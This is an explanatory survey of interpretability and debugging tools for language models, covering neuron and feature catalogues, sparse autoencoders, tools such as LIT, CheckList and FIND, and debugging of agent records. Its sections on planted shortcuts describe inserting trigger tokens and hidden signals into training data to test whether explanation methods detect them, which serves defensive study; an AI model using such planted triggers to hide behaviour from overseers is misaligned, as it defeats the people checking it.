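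Colouring the dots by their position in the sentence can show whether a head works mainly by position or by meaning. The map has the usual distortions of t-SNE and UMAP. It can also mislead by placing a query close to a key from a different sentence, or from a later position that GPT-2 can't use. Such a pair shows what the head would match if the key were available, whereas a line in BertViz shows where the head drew information from.

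Anthropic has since built an interactive tool for studying attention heads called HeadVis, which RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists under May 2026.

### Catalogues of neurons

Maps show which activations resemble each other, but a researcher still has to work out what the groups have in common. A catalogue starts from single units. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each layer, and a program can make a page for every one:

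1. It runs the model on a large collection of texts and records the neuron's activation at every token.
2. It prints the passages with the highest activations and shades each token by its activation.
3. It draws a histogram of the activations, which shows how often the neuron is active and how strongly.
4. It lists the output tokens that the neuron promotes. When active, a neuron adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activation, to the running total at that position. Multiplying w by the decoding matrix D gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
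5. It gives some of the passages to a language model, which writes a short label.

A dark token in a catalogue is one at which the neuron was strongly active. The shaded passages look like the heat maps used to explain single predictions, but a dark token here may have had no influence on anything the model wrote.

A more basic problem with the early catalogues was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For this reason, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A catalogue page that shows both is accurate, but a label such as "cats and cars" doesn't indicate what the neuron is for.

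One response was to group neurons. In an example from Wu, a program reduces the activations of DistilGPT2, a small model, to a few factors, each a pattern shared by many neurons. On a piece of XML, a language for structured documents, separate factors corresponded to line breaks, indentation and tag names. Wu warns that people usually end up forcing meanings onto such factors. The example also covers only one text, so it shows little about how the model behaves on others.

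### Sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things, from superposition, which is one possible cause.

A network with two neurons can store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same value for B and C, so it alone can't tell them apart. But the dot product of the two neurons' values with each concept's direction is 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the others. This works as long as few concepts occur together. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that barely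 interfere with each other.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Given an activation x, it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where each number in z is one feature's activation, x̂ is a reconstruction of x, and f usually sets negative values to zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most of z at zero, either by adding a penalty for large values or by limiting how many can be active. Each column of W_dec is then the direction of one feature. For the small open model Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoders in the Gemma Scope collection turn activations of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features. With 26 layers, that makes about 426,000 features to catalogue.

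A feature page looks like a neuron page, but it describes part of an autoencoder, whose reconstruction of the model's activations can leave things out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much is lost when these reconstructions replace a model's activations at one layer. The model then usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but even a catalogue of 426,000 well-labelled features can lack part of what the model uses.

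### Searching a catalogue by concept

In most catalogues, the user opens a feature's page and tries to work out what the feature represents. Researchers often start instead with a concept they want to find. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive system for searching by concept, using Gemma 2 2B and data from Neuronpedia.

Each feature page uses data from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Neuronpedia supplies samples at several levels of activation and a label that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the most strongly activating ones. A feature that responds to something rare, such as an obscure programming error, may not have activated in any of those passages.

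A search in *ConceptViz* has three phases, with six linked views:

- **Identification.** The user enters a concept such as "interest", which could mean a bank's rates, a hobby or attention. One view helps rephrase the query, and another shows which layers' autoencoders match it best.
- **Interpretation.** A map places the features of the chosen autoencoder by meaning and highlights those close to the query. Selecting a feature opens its example passages.
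- **Validation.** The user types in new sentences to see whether the feature responds as expected. A final view raises or lowers the feature while the model writes and shows how the text changes.

The third phase matters most, because the first two rely on descriptions that may be wrong. If 1% of features seemed to match a concept by accident, one autoencoder would produce 164 false matches. Li and colleagues demonstrated the system with two usage scenarios and a user study, and concluded that it makes finding and checking features more efficient. The scenarios show that a careful user can reach a correct answer with the tool, but not how often an ordinary user settles on the wrong feature. Users could find a tool quick and pleasant and still make that mistake just as often.

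Public catalogues have kept growing since. In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced that it had added Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection that Li and colleagues used.

### The same neuron with a different meaning

Labeling a unit from the examples that most activate it can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated a given neuron often seemed to share a clear concept, but the top sentences from another dataset seemed to share a different one. The same was true of combinations of neurons.

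They traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to items in a list. Its top passages would all be about ingredients in a collection of recipes, and about league tables in a collection of sports reports. Labelling the neuron "ingredients" or "league tables" on a catalogue page would look convincing, but wouldn't predict how it responds to a list of passengers.

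Collecting examples from several datasets is the obvious remedy. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) applies the concern about datasets to recent work on neurons, and notes that one original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate problematic behaviour before anyone sees it. A catalogue of examples from ordinary text is least reliable for that purpose, because the important inputs are missing from the text.

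Sampling across the whole range of activations also helps, since the passages with the highest activations may represent far less than 1% of the occasions on which the neuron was active. But if a neuron has a second role in 1% of cases, a random sample of 20 passages will still miss it 82% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 passages, which is too many for people to read for each of 426,000 features, so a program has to do most of the checking.

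### Testing a label

A good label should predict what happens on texts that nobody used to write it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
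- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the estimates in its place, and found that they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This test covered strong activations.
- An agent wrote new texts from the description. Some activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

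The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the overly broad description "American places" would still do well when the other passages are about cooking and software. Near misses, such as passages about Utah, would be a harder test. The second test is stronger because a vague description would give poor token-by-token estimates. Writing new texts addresses the BERT illusion most directly, because the agent isn't limited to the original dataset.

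Interventions, such as raising a feature and watching the output in the last view of *ConceptViz*, test whether a label fits what the feature causes, but not what activates it. The two can differ, as when a feature that responds to descriptions of the Eiffel Tower makes the model write "France". Readers would be likely to label this feature "Eiffel Tower" if a page showed only the passages that activate it, or "France" if the page showed only the tokens it promotes.

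Even a label that passes some of these tests may not describe anything the model learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran very many tests without correcting for chance. Meloux and colleagues cite evidence that token scores, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a catalogue, that could mean making the same pages for an untrained copy of the model and checking whether they look any less convincing.

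### The renewed case for single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the examples that persuaded them to do so. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

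The older measurements were discouraging. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project he started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

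Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting neurons would. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. The percentage also depends on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one job that grew, but someone who saw only the passages might count two. Cammarata acknowledges this, adds that the percentage also depends on how many weak activations one includes, and treats it as a rough guide.

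Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of faults in the tools. A neuron that responded to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated uses, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the running total. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

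The 1% and the 90% measure different things. Shone and Dunlap counted the occasions on which a neuron added two things together, while Cammarata audited how many jobs a pole has overall. A neuron could do one thing in legal texts and another in recipes without ever adding the two together. Shone and Dunlap also read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so they might have missed a second concept that doesn't.

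*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons to detect harmful text. It selects them by the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and their lens readings, without any further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is evidence that the descriptions hold for new texts, at least for the subjects tested.

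### Objections and counter-measurements

*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

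Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's figures. Someone can understand every neuron in a catalogue without understanding the model, just as they can know every word in a dictionary without understanding a book written with those words.

Other researchers disagree about how few neurons matter at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons need no more units than circuits made of autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

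That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In every family of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
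| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire's own test model also looked less sparse when the count included the neurons in one always-on expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. By that count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, and it needed 12% when inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together.

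These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model can use 286,000 neurons for one token even if each of them has a clear meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### How neuron pages would differ from feature pages

If the argument for using neurons is correct, catalogues could show parts of the model itself, without the second network and its reconstruction errors. Their pages would also need a different layout.

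Pages about neurons would need to show negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the running total both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so only when its activation is negative, which reverses the direction of its vector, w. A page that listed only the highest positive activations would miss these passages, and one that multiplied w by the decoding matrix without first reversing w would show the wrong tokens as promoted.

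The same neuron shows why a page should put outputs next to inputs. Its automatic description, written from the passages that activate it, doesn't mention "John". The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible if you look only at those passages, but the output shows that "John" is what they have in common. The accuracy of this reading depends on the lens used to produce it, and lenses are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a version of the lens with separate corrections for different groups of activations finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

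Pages could also group passages by how the model uses the neuron in them. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier parts of the model activate a neuron and which later parts use its output, then sort the cases into modes. Most of the neurons they studied had a single or clearly dominant mode. Some were polysemantic, and for those a page could show each mode separately, with its frequency. One neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a plain list of top passages would probably leave out and a single label would hide.

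Histograms of neuron activations would need labels for different parts of the range. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise there. A page could mark these regions and show separate examples from the middle, where a neuron described as "the Titanic" may respond more broadly to voyages and steam engines.

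Neuron pages may not suit every part of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks models pack extra concepts (superposition) into the running total that passes between layers, but not into the neurons of the feed-forward parts. One reason is that the running total has to hold much more in limited space, and another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, a complete catalogue would need neuron pages for the feed-forward parts and autoencoder features or a lens for the vectors between them.

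## Finding errors with visualization

A catalogue of neurons suits someone who wants to know what a model contains. Debugging starts with a wrong output and ends when the model no longer produces outputs like it. It usually takes six steps:

1. Notice a failure.
2. Find similar failures, to learn how common the problem is and what the cases share.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
4. Test the hypothesis by changing something, such as a word in the input, and running the model again.
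5. Repair the model, its training data or the program around it.
6. Retest, both on the failures and on cases the model used to get right.

Some researchers call the first four steps debugging, but *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) uses the word only for work that also fixes or reduces the problem.

Finding and fixing errors requires both local and global views. A local view can help explain one wrong answer, but it can't show how common the error is. Repairing the model also requires a global view, because fixes to individual predictions can together make the model worse. Of the 15 debugging studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni review, ten showed people only local explanations, two showed only global ones, and three showed both.

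Switching between separate tools makes finding errors harder. *Visualizing Interpretability* (2025), a project based on a survey and interviews with practitioners, lists fragmented workflows among the limitations of existing tools. Many developers don't use such tools. Li, Wang and colleagues surveyed 38 developers of language models in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022). To understand and debug a model, 89.5% watched its training loss and 84.2% logged intermediate results, while only 34.2% used tools made for understanding models.

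### One error in the Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIT, a program that puts local and global views in one browser window. The top half contains a map and a table of the examples, and an editor for changing their text. The bottom half has tabs for predictions, heat maps, attention and summary statistics. When a user selects a group of points on the map, LIT recalculates the statistics for that group.

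In one of their cases, a model called T5 summarizes news articles. The user finds an error and looks for its origin as follows:

1. A plot shows one dot per summary, placed by how closely the summary matches a reference. The user picks one with a middling score and reads it. It says that Alastair Cook, a cricketer, "was replaces as captain by former captain", which is wrong.
2. Another view shows the probability of each token. The model gave "by" a probability of 28.7%, so the wrong turn was no fluke.
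3. The user asks for training examples that produced similar activations. Among the 25 nearest, "captain" appears 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times.

Tenney and colleagues think these counts suggest that the training data strongly biased the model towards the wrong phrase. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it isn't tested in this case. Articles similar to one about a cricket captain would often contain "captain" anyway, so the counts need a comparison, perhaps with the neighbours of a correct summary about another captain. Lee and colleagues note that, in general, similarity can identify related training data without establishing that it caused the output. A simple first test would be to replace "captain" with "manager" in the article and see whether the phrase changes. A stronger test would be to remove the similar training examples and retrain the model.

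The case also leaves out the search for similar failures, which another of their cases illustrates better. There, a model decides whether a pronoun refers to a person with a given occupation, such as a technician, or to someone else, such as a customer. Comparing two sentences that differ only in the pronoun can raise a suspicion of gender bias. To test this, the user selects all the sentences about occupations in which women hold fewer than 25% of the jobs. When the pronoun in these sentences referred to the worker, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% of the time for female ones, which showed that the problem extended beyond the original pair.

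### Turning one failure into many test cases

LIT can find similar cases only if the loaded dataset contains them. Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film reviews for the word "not" and found 56 examples, all of which their BERT model had classified correctly. They then edited one of these reviews, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. The model seemed to handle negation well.

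*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and program that generates new test cases from templates. The user replaces parts of a sentence that the model got wrong with lists of alternatives. For example, "I didn't love the food" becomes a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a noun. Three negations, four verbs and ten nouns make 120 sentences, all of which the model should classify as negative. The program reports the share that the model gets wrong.

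Users can also test a model without knowing the correct answers. In an invariance test, they make a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping one city for another, and check that the prediction stays the same. In a directional test, they make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The table shows failure rates, in percent, for three commercial systems in November 2019 and for two open models.

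| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" should be negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
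| Changing a place name should not change the prediction | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The BERT model in the table was trained on the same collection of film reviews that Tenney and colleagues used, and it got 92.7% of the standard test right. It is a different model from theirs, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a perfect score on 56 sentences containing "not" is weak evidence about negation in general, partly because a search for "not" misses contractions such as "wasn't".

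CheckList has some of the best evidence of usefulness among debugging tools. In a user study, practitioners with it created more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. Its main display is only a table of failure rates with examples, which doesn't show why the model fails, but users can rerun the same tests after repairing the model. They have to think of a behaviour before testing it, although a list of capabilities, such as handling negation and coping with typos, helps.

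### Finding the stage that failed

Once developers can reliably reproduce a failure, they need to find its cause. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for translation models with a view for each stage of the computation. In the main example, a German sentence means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets", but the model drops "dunkel" ("dark") and produces "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets." The user checks five possible causes in turn.

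| Stage | What the user looks at | What the view shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the German | Training sentences with activations similar to those at "dunkel" | Mostly other uses of "dunkel", so the model read the word correctly |
| Representing the English so far | Training sentences with activations similar to those at "gets" | Contexts in which "dark" or "darkness" could follow |
| Attention | Lines between the German and English words | A strong link to "dunkel" at the right position |
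| Predicting the next word | The likeliest words and their probabilities | "to" slightly ahead of "dark" |
| Search | The tree of partial translations that the program kept | No branch with "dark" |

The search stage matters because the program keeps the K best partial translations instead of just taking the most likely word each time. It extends each one and again keeps the best K. A translation that is slightly less probable at first can still be chosen if its later words are more probable, but only if the program keeps it long enough, and in this example "dark" never entered the search tree.

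The user then clicks on "dark" to force it into the translation, and the model completes the sentence correctly. Because this changes one decision and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, it shows that the model could produce the right translation once it had the right word. Strobelt and colleagues think a larger K would probably have found that word, but this test doesn't show that. Testing it directly would mean rerunning the sentence with a larger K, then translating many other sentences the same way to see whether any get worse.

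Attention is weak evidence about which words led to a prediction, but it is useful here because the user only wants to rule out that the model overlooked "dunkel". Even that conclusion is tentative, because a strong attention link doesn't guarantee that the model used the information correctly.

### Following an error through to the retest

In a case study of *DeepNLPVis*, a tool that Li and colleagues built, an expert went through all six steps to debug a BERT model that classified film reviews with 93.23% accuracy. The tool scores a word at a given layer by adding random noise to the word's vector there and measuring how much the prediction changes. The direction of the change shows which class the word supports.

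The expert selected all the misclassified reviews on a map and displayed the words that contributed most to their predictions. "Dvd" stood out as strongly negative, and it appeared in 39 negative and 14 positive training examples. The expert suspected a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a good reason for it. A diagram of one misclassified review supported this by showing that the negative influence of "dvd" persisted through the layers to the position from which the model makes its prediction.

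The expert removed "dvd" from all 53 examples. After similar checks, the expert also removed "subconscious" and corrected two conflicting labels, one of them on a phrase containing "superficial". After retraining, the model correctly classified eight of the examples it had previously misclassified.

Eight corrected examples are a small success and provide little evidence of how the model would perform on new reviews. Reported test accuracy also rose to 93.92%, about 13 more correct answers out of 1,821. But the expert had added trainable layers to the model by then, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the data repair. Retraining with each change separately would have shown how much each one helped.

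The diagnosis also depended on judgment, because the display shows that a model relies on a word, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether it should. The word "care" appeared in 191 negative and 100 positive examples, and the same expert considered its negative score reasonable because critics often write "who cares". A critic who advises readers to wait for the DVD is also being negative.

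### Planting shortcuts to test token scores

The expert noticed "dvd" because the display gave it a prominent place. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether token scores generally do this, by planting shortcuts in the training data. Their test, which avoids the circularity of deletion tests, has four steps:

1. They copy some of the original texts, insert made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and let these tokens decide the label. The new examples make the dataset 20% larger.
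2. They train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. They test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model is right almost 100% of the time and the second 50%, which is chance. The first model must therefore be using the planted tokens.
4. They calculate token scores for the first model and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In another, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third special token is also present. In the last, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and their order determines the label. Similar shortcuts occur in real data. For example, models trained on film reviews learned to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text.

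Besides LIME, integrated gradients and gradient times input, they tested the length of the gradient:

s_i = √(Σ_k (∂F/∂e_ik)²)

This measures how sensitive the output F is to token i, but not whether the token raises or lowers F. The table shows precision, the share of top-scored tokens that were planted, for three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. The averages are over the nine combinations.

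| Scoring method | BERT, average | BERT, lowest | LSTM, average | LSTM, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, in the best setting for each model | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT but the worst of the four for the LSTM, an older type of network. Small changes to a method also had large effects. Averaging the slopes in each token's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel out. With integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros did much worse on BERT than a baseline made of its mask token.

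A precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut often means that the method found one token and missed the other. For the LSTM, gradient length had a precision of about 0.5 on online comments whose label depended on a pair of tokens. A reader would have had to go through the 26 highest-scored tokens on average to see both, so someone who looked at only the top few would misunderstand the rule.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. They did not test models that generate text or models of today's size, and each result comes from a single training run. A developer with another model would do better to plant a similar shortcut in a copy of it and see which scores find it. This test still doesn't show whether a person reading the scores would notice the shortcut. A reader could easily overlook "dvd" in a film review, though "#0" would look odd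 there.

### Defects that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used only images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class so that the model learned to use it, then compared these models with normal ones that ignored the planted signals.

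When a hand X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from the defective model mostly highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four scoring methods, where 1 is identical. The normal model didn't use the tag, but its maps still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore blame a model that was working properly. The methods did worse on the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

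If the developer looks only at X-rays without the tag, the heat maps have nothing to highlight that would reveal the problem. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps differed considerably on such images, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, but a developer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew about the possible planted signals. The table shows the median answers.

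| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Defective model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on an idea that the user defines, such as stripes. They were the only explanation that led people to reject the defective model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. That is a little harsh, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, although a 3 means that people were undecided about a model they should have rejected.

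*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that works across all types of explanation, and according to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Still, the experiment with 200 people is a reason not to assume that users will notice what a measure can detect.

### When people's corrections improve a model

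The survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni includes more encouraging results. In one study, the inventors of LIME asked crowdworkers to look at explanations of ten predictions and mark words that shouldn't matter. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and the model performed better on new data after every round.

In *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), people corrected the model's features instead of single predictions. The classifiers summarized each text as 30 features, which a final layer of weights turned into a decision. For each feature, a program drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten crowdworkers then said which class, if any, the cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with how the model used the feature, the researchers switched it off.

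The final layer computes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f is the list of features, W the weights, b a list of constants and Q a table of ones with the same shape as W. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Setting a column of Q to zero removes that feature from every decision. The researchers then retrained the final layer so that it could adjust.

| Task | Features switched off, on average | Measure | Before | After |
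|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 of 30 | Gender gap in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 of 30 | Gender gap in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Christianity or atheism, newsgroup posts like the training data | 14.3 of 30 | F1 score | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Christianity or atheism, web pages from elsewhere | 14.3 of 30 | F1 score | 0.731 | 0.799 |

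The newsgroup model had learned that names such as Keith and Gregg indicated atheism, because people with those names wrote many of the posts. Without these features, the model did slightly worse on similar posts but better on web pages, so a developer who retested it only on newsgroup posts would have concluded that the repair had failed.

The method made gender bias worse on a third task, detecting abusive language, where it switched off 12 features based on the crowdworkers' choices. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The crowdworkers had kept these features because they correctly judged the phrases to be abusive. The word clouds had shown the gender problem too, but the crowdworkers weren't asked about it. One person then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 on average.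 This reduced the bias on most measures but lowered the F1 score by 4% and 1% on the two test sets.

*FIND* seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, since nobody had to suspect the name Keith beforehand. This is partly because people looked at every feature the classifier had, including those not involved in any known error. The planted blur was also hard to see, while a list of first names is obviously irrelevant to religion. But this approach depends on having few features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that BERT has 768 features before its final layer, which would take a lot of human effort to inspect. A person can't read through the hundreds of thousands catalogued for a current model.

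The 15 studies are also a favourable sample. The survey leaves out work that reveals bugs without fixing them. Four of the studies simulated the human feedback, and only two used BERT or a similar pretrained model. Five used the same newsgroup collection, which researchers already knew to be full of misleading clues.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Crowdworkers might miss problems that experts would catch. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with people who build models for a living. The model used tables of census records, not text, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants used either SHAP or another popular tool, which fits a model made of a separate curve for each input so that users can see exactly how each input affects the prediction.

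The researchers observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they answered questions about the data and the model. They had built in six common problems, including these:

- For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average. This made predicted income jump at 38. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong.
- They gave one category of employer three different names. One of the 11 noticed.
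- They included education twice, in two forms, which splits its importance between two bars. Three of the 11 noticed.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted, and each question pointed to the part of the data with the problem. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

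Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts. Across all groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

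People who saw the separate curves read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were wrong. In a later paper, Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners or ordinary users misused or over-trusted such tools, so the result isn't limited to one company. A debugging tool should therefore make it easy to test a suspicion. In LIT, a user who doubts an explanation can edit the sentence and see a new prediction at once, while participants in the survey saw only fixed charts.

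### Reading the records of agents

Developers now often debug agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs and opening web pages. An agent's record contains its instructions, everything it wrote, each action and each result. It can be far longer than the texts that older visualization tools were made for. The experts who tried *DeepNLPVis* expected its diagrams to become cluttered if the input ran to several hundred words.

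The length also means that developers need to look for early errors that affect later steps. Suppose an agent misreads a file name at step 12, builds on the mistake, and reports a wrong result at step 90. A heat map for the final answer might highlight step 89. The developer needs an overview of the steps to find the first wrong one, and then the full text of that step to understand the mistake.

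AGDebugger (2025) is most useful for testing a hypothesis about one run of a team of agents that send each other messages. A developer can edit an earlier message and run the agents again from there, much as a user of *Seq2Seq-Vis* forces "dark" into a translation. Docent (2025) is more useful for finding similar failures in a large collection of records. It uses a language model to search for behaviour that the developer describes and to group the results.

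Testing an edit by rerunning an agent takes more care than forcing a word in a translation, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the agent normally succeeds half the time, one success after an edit is almost no evidence that the edit helped. If the edit had no effect, five successes in five attempts would happen only about 3% of the time.

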